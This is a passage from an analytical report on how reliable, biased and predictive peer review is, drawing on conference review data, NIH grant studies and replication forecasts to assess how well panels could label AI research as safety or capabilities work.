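| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.156 | 0.19 | 25% |

The model's correlations are slightly higher than the observed ones because it adjusts for the information lost when reviewers must choose from a few permitted ratings. The last column comes from a simulated conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the best average first-round ratings. A "top-tenth" paper is one that would rank in the top 10% over a very large number of independent reviews. If all reviewers share a mistaken taste, the model counts that taste as quality.

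Between 2023 and 2025, while the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as high ratings became rarer and more papers scored near the acceptance threshold. As a result, roughly the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking of more papers.

Most of the sudden jump in 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. ICLR reduced its scale from six levels to four, and papers had about 3.1 reviews each at the time of the analysis, compared with 3.9 the year before. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Lower correlation between reviewers explained 0.7 of those points, and the other two changes explained the rest.

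The downward trend also appears only in first-round ratings. Final ratings, which ICLR records after authors reply and reviewers discuss the paper, show no clear change in reliability from 2018 to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that these later stages correct the problem.

### More agreement and worse choices

Among ICLR 2025 papers that authors didn't withdraw, the observed correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 in the final round. Reviewers raised about 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. Most of the raised ratings had started below the same paper's other ratings. Reviewers may have learned from the authors' replies, or they may just have moved towards their colleagues' ratings.

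Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if reviewers changed their ratings without learning anything new about the papers. They generated first-round ratings for simulated papers of known quality. Then they adjusted each rating by the change made to a real rating with the same starting value and a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. The changes therefore depended only on the initial scores.

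In the simulation of 2025, agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. In the simulation of 2024, agreement rose from 0.17 to 0.27 and the share fell from 62.8% to 59.6%. About a third of the papers the changes added to the list belonged there, compared with half of those they removed.

Suppose, for example, that one paper has ratings of 8, 8 and 3, an average of 6.33, and another has 8, 6 and 6, an average of 6.67. If colleagues persuade the reviewer who gave the 3 to give a 6, the first paper's average rises to 7.33, above the second's. If that reviewer was no more likely to be wrong than the others, the panel has discarded a useful warning.

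The simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while making worse decisions. It doesn't show that this happened at ICLR, because real reviewers can correct misunderstandings, and the observed rise in agreement was larger than the simulated one. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

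### Agreement among strong proposals

The main objection to the lowest reliability figures is range restriction. When a study includes only strong proposals, agreement looks lower than it would across the whole pool, even if the reviewers are just as good.

| Proposal | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

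The two sets of scores differ by one point on every proposal. Their correlation is 0.84 across all six proposals but zero across the three stronger ones, S, T and U. Reliability depends on the differences between proposals, and leaving out the weak ones shrinks those differences without reducing the disagreement about each proposal.

NIH's records show how large the effect can be. In a sample of 2,076 applications of every quality from 2014 to 2016, the reliability of a single preliminary score was 0.34, and that of an average of three was 0.61. The second figure is three times Forscher and colleagues' estimate for three reviewers. But among only about the best two-thirds of these applications, the estimated reliability of a single score falls to zero. All 25 applications in the UW–Madison experiment had won funding, so reviewers might have shown no agreement about them even if they could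 easily tell a good application from a bad one.

Agreement falls to zero partly because the calculation uses the same scores to select the best applications and to measure agreement. An application with one poor score can only get into the top group if another reviewer scored it very highly, so poor scores in that group come with strong disagreement. New reviewers would probably agree somewhat more than the calculation suggests.

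The Norwegian funders illustrate the difference between agreement and reliability. On a 1-to-7 scale, individual scores at the Foundation Dam were only 0.54 points from the application's average, the smallest gap of the four funders. Yet its single-review reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18, because its applications all had similar scores. At the Kavli Trust, the gap was 1.00, but reliability was 0.26 because scores varied much more between applications.

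This may also explain why some studies report excellent agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, found that reviewers agreed very closely even before they discussed the proposals, and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. When reviewers give almost everyone a high score, their scores will usually be close together but may be little help in choosing between applicants.

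Reliability across the whole pool is the right measure for a funder rejecting weak proposals, and it is fairly good. The lower figure is more relevant to choosing among finalists, because the panel then has to compare similar proposals. Range restriction doesn't explain the NeurIPS results, since the organisers chose the duplicated papers at random from all submissions.

### Experts chosen to differ

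Another objection is that reviewers shouldn't always agree. Harnad argued that some disagreement is informative and even essential to science. A funder may choose one reviewer who knows the theory, another who knows the experiments and a third who knows how companies might use the results. If all three gave the same score for the same reasons, two of them would add little.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge increases disagreement among reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may notice problems that informed people judge differently. They may also have received the most difficult applications, since the funders didn't assign reviewers at random.

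Cortes and Lawrence made the related argument that if committees are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones. A type of research that one committee undervalues then still has a chance with another, which it would not have if every committee shared the same prejudice.

These are good reasons not to judge a panel by how closely its members agree, but they are weaker reasons to accept disagreement between panels. Suppose every panel has a theorist who gives a proposal 2, an experimenter who gives it 5 and an industry expert who gives it 8. The members disagree sharply, but every panel's average is 5 and the applicant gets the same result each time. Differences in expertise make a decision depend on luck only when the mix of expertise varies between panels, which can easily happen with three or four reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that too much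 disagreement makes funding decisions unstable even if every reviewer has sound reasons.

On an AI safety panel, the reviewer who knows how companies train models may be the only one to see that a method would speed up capabilities research. Averaging that reviewer's low score with two favourable ones could hide the warning. But the funder also needs to know whether another reviewer with the same background would have given the same warning, which none of these studies measured.

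### From quality scores to safety labels

Panels would agree more easily on a label of "safety" or "capabilities" than on a score from 1 to 9 if most proposals were clear cases, because the label is much coarser. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, both committees rejected 462 of the 882 papers, and another 118 were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. The committees would have needed very different views to disagree about many of those papers.

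*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff to scores on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, with scores below 2.0 counted as fundable, and measured how often pairs of reviewers were on the same side of it. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications, but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Agreement on a label depends heavily on how many cases are close to the cutoff. Two reviewers who gave an application 3 and 4 agreed that it was unfundable, while two who gave it 1.8 and 2.1 disagreed.

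Labeling proposals by topic should therefore be fairly easy. Applicants state their topic in the proposal, much as they state their track record, which was the most reliable criterion in the study of 412 scientists. Language models that applied one definition of AI safety to conference papers also agreed closely, which supports this. A panel could probably sort most proposals by topic more consistently than NIH reviewers score applications for quality, if the funder gives it a clear definition.

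Coarse labels help much less when they are based on effect. The NeurIPS committees also had only two labels, accept and reject, and they disagreed on 23% of papers. Turning scores into labels removes small disagreements when both scores are on the same side of the cutoff, but gives a paper opposite labels when the scores fall on either side. Coarse scales also discard information by creating ties. In the ICLR model, so many papers would tie on the four rating levels of 2027 that even reviewers who made no errors would find only 77.5% of the top 32% of papers.

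Rare labels are even harder to apply consistently. Suppose two panels' average estimates of projects' differential safety value follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. If each panel flags the half of proposals it rates lowest, then when one panel flags a proposal, the other has a two-thirds chance of flagging it too. If each flags only the lowest 10%, that chance is about a third.

NeurIPS 2021 provides a real example of a rare yes-or-no label. Reviewers could flag papers for an ethics review, for reasons that included harmful applications, privacy and poor research practice. Of the 882 papers that two committees reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not purely random. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other had only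 about a 13% chance of flagging it too. Raw agreement was about 96%, but kappa was only about 0.11.

This result is probably the closest of these to flagging capability side effects, because some reasons for an ethics flag require judging how people will use the work. But it may be too pessimistic, since ethics was a minor part of the review form, and Beygelzimer and colleagues report that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. A panel whose main job was to look for capability side effects, with examples of what counts, might do much better. On the other hand, a funding panel might find the task harder because it has only a plan to judge, while NeurIPS reviewers had finished papers.

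The scores for significance also suggest that effects are hard to judge. Of the NIH criteria, significance is the closest to a measure of how much a project will matter, and scoring it with even modest reliability took the most reviewers. Estimating capability side effects requires a similar forecast.

Safety labels also leave more room than quality scores for consistent differences between reviewers. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' general harshness or generosity accounted for only about 9% of the variance in scores. Reviewers of AI safety proposals can also differ consistently in λ, the harm they assign to capability progress. Unlike general harshness, differences in λ move scores furthest apart on the projects with the largest side effects, which are the ones a funder most needs the panel to catch.

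## Studies of bias in reviewers' judgments

Experiments in which two panels review the same work can't detect a bias that both panels share. Such a bias is also hard to see in ordinary scores, because low scores for one group of proposals could reflect either prejudice or weaker proposals.

Researchers have several ways to distinguish reviewer bias from real differences in the quality of proposals. They can assign reviewers at random, so that specialists and outsiders see equally good proposals on average. They can send out copies of one proposal under different names, so that only the applicant's apparent identity varies. Or they can compare funding decisions with an outside measure of quality, such as citations. This last method works on real decisions, but its results are only as reliable as the measure. The best known studies of each kind come from medical research and concern the quality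 of proposals, so they apply to safety labels only by analogy.

### Proposals close to a reviewer's own work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They collected 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease and recruited 142 accomplished researchers, only some of whom had published on the disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10. The proposals were anonymous, and the reviewers worked alone.

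The team measured how close each reviewer was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's medical keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. Closer reviewers gave lower scores. The estimated difference between the closest and most distant pairs was 0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on the statistical controls, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6 points. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Self-interest is a less likely explanation, because reviewers trying to protect their own research from competition should have been especially hard on new ideas close to their own work, and they weren't.

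About 14 people scored each proposal in this experiment, so most proposals had a mixture of near and distant reviewers, but many funders use about three reviewers. If one proposal goes to three reviewers at the 10th percentile of distance and another goes to three at the 90th, the second gains about 0.7 points for reasons unrelated to its merit. This could easily happen in AI safety, where a proposal on a popular topic may be reviewed by three specialists while one on an unusual topic may get none.

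Highly novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues defined novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores. This evidence is weaker than the result on closeness, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. Very novel projects may also be worse on average. But a systematic review of 105 studies, which Wang cites, concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work.

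This bias would harm a safety funder without protecting it much, because it would count against new approaches to alignment as well as new ways of training more capable models.

### Favouritism and knowledge in the same reviewer

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied NIH funding decisions and found that reviewers were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased towards them.

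An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method in detail. Li used nearly 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so connected applicants would probably do better even with impartial reviewers. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific records are similar.

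Li also needed to know how good the unfunded projects were. NIH applicants often apply when their research is nearly finished, and many publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic within about a year of the review, and counted the citations those papers eventually received.

In the draft, Li reports that each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li estimated that bias accounted for 0.5 points of this, about as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member was connected to the applicant. For these applicants, an extra 100 citations went with a rise of about 1.1 points in the chance of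 funding, compared with 0.7 points for applicants connected only to a temporary member.

Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had ignored these connections. Fewer applicants with connections would have won funding, but the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. In the published paper, Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the losses from favouritism, which seems right for such a small difference.

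The result is less reassuring for a funder worried about capability side effects, because a paper can be highly cited whether it helps or harms. A training method that every AI company adopts will collect thousands of citations, and a reviewer who had championed it would look very well informed by Li's measure.

Li found that closeness raises scores, while Boudreau and colleagues found that it lowers them, possibly because they measured different kinds of closeness. In Boudreau and colleagues' medical school experiment, reviewers were close to a topic and didn't know whose proposal they were reading. The NIH reviewers Li studied knew the applicant's name, had used that person's work, and discussed the application with colleagues. Reviewers may well be hard on familiar ideas but kind to familiar researchers. AI safety grantmakers who know who is applying are in a position more like that of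 the NIH reviewers.

### Personal ties, sex and race

In the most famous study of favouritism in grant review, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold compared the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for postdoctoral fellowship applicants with the applicants' publication records. The scores were confidential, and they went to court to obtain them. The Independent reported in 1997 that they found a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as a man to be rated equally. Applicants of either sex were also more likely to win a fellowship if the panel knew they had worked with a colleague of one of its members.

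Wold told Läkartidningen (1996), a Swedish medical journal, that a personal relationship with the reviewers was clearly a "merit". The study also portrayed the council's conflict-of-interest rules as ineffective. If panel members favour their colleagues' collaborators, asking the connected reviewer to leave removes that reviewer's biased score but not the bias in the others' scores.

These findings come from a single competition in 1994, and publications were only part of what the reviewers had to judge. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), who reused the applications to test language models, report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that reviewers scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence separately. The researchers who first reproduced the study in full, using archived records, warned in Dementia Researcher that a single number can come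 to stand for a much wider set of arguments.

A more recent experiment on NIH proposals found little or no bias by sex or race. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, used the same 412 scientists and 48 proposals as their study of reliability. They replaced the applicants' names with invented ones that suggested a White man, a White woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Each reviewer received three proposals, two of them apparently from White men, so that the experiment's purpose wouldn't be obvious.

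The invented names made no significant difference to the overall scores. Forscher and colleagues also ruled out an average advantage for White men of half a point or more on the 9-point scale. For comparison, the original NIH scores of the funded and unfunded proposals were two points apart. Because other researchers might have analysed the data differently, the team repeated the analysis with 4,536 combinations of reasonable choices, and 99.7% of the resulting estimates showed no significant bias in favour of White or male applicants.

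This is strong evidence about the first round of scoring, though the reviewers knew they were in a study and had few proposals to read. They also never met as a panel, so bias could still enter during discussion. Unequal success rates alone don't show bias. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, examined a gender gap in a Danish programme that hides applicants' identities from reviewers, which makes direct bias by reviewers very unlikely. Similarly, if a safety funder rejected most applicants from AI companies, that alone wouldn't show that its reviewers were prejudiced against them.

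### Conflict-of-interest rules in a small field

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover personal and institutional ties. NIH bars reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, advisees and colleagues. Li points out that the rules don't cover reviewers who merely find an applicant's work useful for their own research.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds AI safety research, lets its advisers, affiliates and contractors apply for grants, and external reviewers then play "an important role" in assessing their applications (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). Using external reviewers is a sensible precaution against loyalty to the foundation, but a reviewer may still have built a career on the applicant's research agenda or work for a company that would use the results.

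Such overlaps are hard to avoid in AI safety. Google DeepMind helps fund the foundation's multi-agent call, industry helps fund the Alignment Project, and some LTFF grantees later join AI companies. In a narrow research area, most of the people who understand a proposal may have worked with the applicant or competed with them for money. A funder that excluded all of them would have to rely on people who know much less.

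An invented example shows when that would be worthwhile. Suppose connected experts overrate a project by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders have no bias but a standard deviation of 2.5. The expected squared error of the average of n independent reviewers is the variance divided by n, plus the bias squared.

| Number of reviewers | Error with connected experts | Error with outsiders |
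|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.63 |

With three reviewers, the funder does better with the biased experts than with outsiders. Outsiders are better only if there are at least six of them.

The example is probably too favorable to outsiders. In the medical school experiment, distant reviewers' scores varied no more than specialists' but were higher. If outsiders all miss the same flaws, they share a bias. This could be a serious problem when they judge capability side effects. For example, ten reviewers who have never trained a large model may all fail to notice that a proposed monitoring tool would also make training cheaper.

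A funder could instead ask connected experts for information and let other people score the proposal. For example, an engineer at an AI company could explain whether companies already use a similar method. But Li said in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that it is much harder to say "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". The engineer still chooses which facts to mention, and the scorers may not know enough to notice what is missing.

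Favouritism can also do harm before a panel meets. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li observed that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and their applications. A researcher who thinks supporters of a rival agenda control the money may not apply at all. Studies that compare scores would miss this effect, because people who don't apply receive no scores.

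### Biases that could affect a safety label

No one appears to have measured bias in experts' judgments of whether AI research is safety or capabilities research. Studies in other fields provide evidence for some of the likely biases, but others are only suspected.

Reviewers' belief in their own agendas is the bias with the best indirect support, because Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work they used. A reviewer who has spent years on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, may expect too much safety progress from another interpretability project and accept large side effects in return. However, the medical school experiment suggests that the same reviewer might be unusually critical of the project's details. O'Brien and colleagues' anonymous survey couldn't test this for AI safety, but a funder could test it by recording its reviewers' specialisms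 and assigning reviewers to proposals at random.

There is less evidence on whether familiar vocabulary sways reviewers. Reviewers gave low scores to proposals with unusual combinations of keywords, which suggests that they are uncomfortable with proposals that don't fit established categories. But those scores were for impact, and the proposals combined unusual topics, not just unusual words. Ren and colleagues suggest that applicants choose wording to appeal to grantmakers, but this remains untested. If such wording works, panels will pass some capabilities projects described in alignment terms and flag some safety projects described in ordinary machine learning terms.

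A funder could fairly easily test whether wording affects how reviewers label a proposal, using the method that Forscher and colleagues used for applicants' names. It could prepare two versions of the same proposal, one about "reducing harmful errors by autonomous agents" and the other about "improving agent reliability", and send each to half of its reviewers. The planned experiments and budget would be identical, so any consistent difference in the labels would come from the wording.

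An applicant's reputation for caring about safety could affect reviewers in a similar way, though the evidence for this also comes from outside AI safety. An earlier study of conference review, mentioned by Forscher and colleagues, suggested that famous authors and those from prestigious institutions received more favourable reviews, and the Swedish panels seemed to reward personal ties. The finding of little bias by sex or race is almost no evidence about reputation, because the applicants were invented and had no reputation. Within AI safety, the rejected applicant who complained about missing scoring rubrics also suspected that grantmakers' friendly relations with researchers influenced their decisions, but this is only an allegation.

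Reputation can be relevant, though. A researcher who has withheld a dangerous result before may be more likely to do so again, which lowers the expected harm from the project. Hiding applicants' names would remove that information along with the favouritism. A funder could first have reviewers judge the plan without names, then ask whether the applicant's record changes their estimate of the side effects.

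The suspicion that employees of AI companies would be too lenient towards capabilities work is also untested. Field's survey gives it some support, since respondents from industry took catastrophic risks less seriously than safety researchers did, but they weren't judging proposals. Company employees could pass more projects for a good reason, such as knowing that their employers already use the method.

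A funder could give the same proposals to company employees and to academics with similar technical experience, and ask both groups for separate estimates of B, C and λ. If the employees gave lower values of λ, the groups would disagree about how harmful faster progress is. If the employees gave lower values of C, the funder could ask which existing methods they had in mind and check whether companies use them.

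## Whether panels and experts can predict what research will do

A panel whose members agree and are unbiased can still be wrong about what a project will lead to. Checking this means comparing reviewers' judgments with what happened later. Most such comparisons come from medicine and social science, and they use countable outcomes such as citations, patents and successful replications.

### The later record of funded grants

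The largest comparison covers 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Two researchers compared each grant's percentile score with the papers that acknowledged the grant over the next five years, the citations those papers received, and related patents. The percentile is the share of a review group's applications that scored as well or better, so a lower percentile means a stronger score. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents.

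The panels were rewarding more than strong CVs. The 15% figure compares grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. Without adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds, the difference in citations is about 20%, so the measured parts of a CV explain only about a quarter of it.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants at percentile 2 or better clearly received more citations than the rest, but from 3 to 20 the scores hardly separated productive grants from unproductive ones. Of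 the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 334 produced no citations at all.

Fang and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give 1. For predicting whether a grant would get more citations than the median, the AUC was 0.54.

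In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) tested how well review scores predicted the success of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, and found an AUC of only 0.52. They counted a grant as successful if it produced at least one paper among the most cited 10% for its topic, type and year. This is a coarse test. The grants produced 13,507 such papers, or about two each on average, so producing at least one was probably not much of an achievement. The number of top papers rose modestly as scores improved, but the better-scored grants also had bigger budgets, and the link disappeared when Lauer and colleagues counted top papers per million dollars.

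The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because one concerns averages and the other concerns individual grants. In the full data, the mean was 291 citations per grant and the standard deviation was 574. Fifteen per cent of the mean is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Researchers can measure a difference of that size very precisely across more than 100,000 grants, but a panel choosing between two good proposals can do little better than guess which will have more influence.

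NIH makes thousands of awards a year, so even a small average gain is worth having. But if a safety funder made 20 grants and its outcomes varied as much as NIH's, the average across those grants would have a standard error of about 128 citations, and a benefit of 44 citations from good reviewing would be too small to detect.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers another way to reconcile the results by suggesting that panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak proposals but can't rank the ones in between. The claim about the top 2% fits the data, although famous applicants may attract both good scores and citations. The claim about weak proposals has less support. Among funded grants, better scores didn't go with fewer papers at the bottom of the citation ranking, and the data don't include the weakest proposals because they weren't funded.

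The case for "no signal" between percentiles 3 and 20 may also be overstated. Across the top 20 percentiles, each extra point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. With about 4,900 grants at each point, the difference between two neighbouring points has a standard error of around 12 citations, so a real, steady decline of 9.6 per point would be very hard to see from one score to the next.

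### Rejected proposals have no outcome

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argued that none of these comparisons is a valid test of peer review. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded applications were in the best 30 percentiles. Even if the panels were very good at rejecting hopeless projects, this data couldn't show it, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

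Lindner and Nakamura illustrate range restriction, which also lowers agreement among reviewers, with a screening test for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course among people with a wide range of scores, but only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%.

NIH staff also intervened, for good reasons, in ways that make it harder to test the scores against outcomes. About 15% of awards went to applications that the ranking alone would have left out. Staff picked promising applications with worse scores, negotiated changes to fix problems that reviewers had found, and cut budgets and durations. Some projects with bad scores may therefore have improved because of the review, which would make the reviewers look wrong when they were useful. In the larger study of 137,215 grants, worse scores went with more citations among the 1% of funded grants with percentiles above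 50, which hints at this effect.

This is a strong objection to treating 0.52 as a measure of everything a panel can do, but a weaker defence of panels. It shows that panels could have made good predictions without the data revealing them, not that they did. Lindner and Nakamura also worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews. Their proper test would require funding projects at random from across the whole range of scores, which no agency is keen to do with public money.

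Conference papers still exist after they are rejected, so Wang could follow 10,625 submissions that ICLR had turned down. Those with the highest average review scores later collected more citations than a random draw from the same pool would have. Reviewers' average scores therefore predict influence to some degree even among rejected papers, at least for finished machine learning papers. The estimate leaves out the 30% of rejected papers whose citations Wang couldn't verify, and these may well have been the more obscure ones.

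The closest thing to a natural experiment on grant review came when US stimulus money let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that had missed its funding cutoff. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of 458 projects that had met the cutoff. With only 165 projects, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

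*Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* reports on a European study that followed 260 early-career applicants for about ten years. The grant winners did no better than the rejected applicants who later performed best. Comparing all the winners with only the most successful rejected applicants makes the panels look worse, though the winners also had the advantage of the grant money.

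Citations reflect harmful influence as well as beneficial influence, so this evidence shows a safety funder only how well panels predict the size of a project's effect. Among strong proposals, panels predict even that only modestly well. Reviewers might do better if asked a more specific question than how good a project is.

### How to score a forecast

Someone can check a reviewer's prediction against later events if the reviewer makes a forecast, such as "there is a 30% chance that an AI company will report using this method within two years." Later events can't prove a reviewer wrong for giving a proposal a 2, because the reviewer hasn't said what will happen.

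Suppose a reviewer makes that forecast for five safety projects.

| Project | Forecast | Did a company use it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 4 | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 5 | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Average | 54% | 40% | 0.18 |

The average squared error, 0.18, is this reviewer's Brier score. Someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. Confident mistakes add a lot to the score, and the one on project 2 accounts for 70% of this reviewer's total error.

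The Brier score combines two abilities. The first is telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Six pairs can be made of a project that a company used and one that no company used, and the reviewer gave the used project a higher forecast in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The second is calibration, meaning that events the reviewer calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. This reviewer expected companies to use 2.7 of the five projects and they used two, which may be slight overconfidence or luck. Checking calibration properly takes dozens of forecasts.

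Someone who said 40% for all five would have been perfectly calibrated on average but no help in choosing between them. A funder needs forecasts that distinguish between projects and are also calibrated, because it has to rank projects and decide whether the risk from any one of them is too high.

### Forecasting whether findings will replicate

Scientists have made many scored forecasts about replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment to see whether it gets the same result. These forecasts are a convenient test of expert judgment because the question is clear and the answer is usually known within a few years.

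In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of six replications of mouse experiments. On average, the experts put the chance of another statistically significant result at 75%. By the time the paper was published, five of the replications had results, and none had succeeded. Across all their forecasts, including some about the size of the effect, the experts' mean Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

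Knowing the topic didn't help. Experts recruited because their work was close to a particular study made slightly worse predictions about that study than other experts, though the difference could be chance. Experts who were more confident were less accurate.

Five failed replications don't show that cancer researchers can't forecast. Because every replication failed, the Brier score rewarded lower forecasts, and nobody can measure whether the experts could tell good findings from bad. Researchers with more highly cited papers scored better because they gave lower forecasts. The experts may also have been right about the original findings but wrong about how hard the experiments were to repeat, and scientists have since argued about whether the replications were faithful to the original methods.

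Larger projects in social science allow a better test. Many used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. If a contract pays one token and trades at 0.7, the price implies about a 70% chance that the finding will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, with 103 findings and more than 15,000 trades and survey answers. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered a further set of classic experiments on social psychology and decision making.

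| Field | Findings | Average forecast | Replicated | Correlation of forecasts with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer biology | 5 | 75% (survey) | 0% | Can't be calculated |
| Psychology, economics and social science | 103 | 63% (market), 61% (survey) | 49% | 0.58 (market), 0.56 (survey) |
| Classic psychology experiments | 28 | 70% (market), 65% (survey) | 57% | 0.43 (market), 0.26 (survey) |

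In the pooled data, the markets' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 73% of findings and the surveys' for 66%. Guessing would have got about half right, so both showed real skill. In the smaller set, the survey's correlation of 0.26 could be due to chance, because its 95% interval (−0.12 to 0.58) includes zero.

The newest large test comes from SCORE, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded to find better ways of judging research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 37 replications with forecasts from a prediction market and from groups that first discussed each claim in a structured way. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, far above the 0.52 and 0.54 for NIH scores. Three automated methods in the same programme were not consistently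 effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

So experts can foresee some scientific results. Forecasters were too optimistic in every row of the table, but a funder that keeps records of forecasts and results can measure this bias and adjust for it. Markets beat surveys only slightly, so a funder could get most of the benefit of a market by asking its reviewers for probabilities.

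Subject expertise may matter less than funders assume. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants.

Whether a finding will replicate is probably easier to predict than what a grant will produce. Forecasters can read the finished paper and know what the replication team plans to do. Gordon and colleagues found that the strength of a paper's statistical evidence was related to whether its finding replicated. A grant proposal contains a plan and perhaps a pilot study, but no final result for reviewers to evaluate.

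### Picking the better of two AI ideas

One test comes much closer to reading AI proposals. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions left out the results, and the correct answers came from published papers that had compared both ideas.

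Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five each for alignment, reasoning, agents, long inputs and efficient models. Most had published on their topic. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Even picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the figure only to 60%.

The experts did no better than chance, but 45 pairs are too few to show that experts have no skill. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would still get 22 or fewer right about 9% of the time. Each expert also spent only about nine minutes on a pair, less than a grant reviewer would normally spend on a proposal. Still, it seems safe to say that experts aren't highly accurate at this task.

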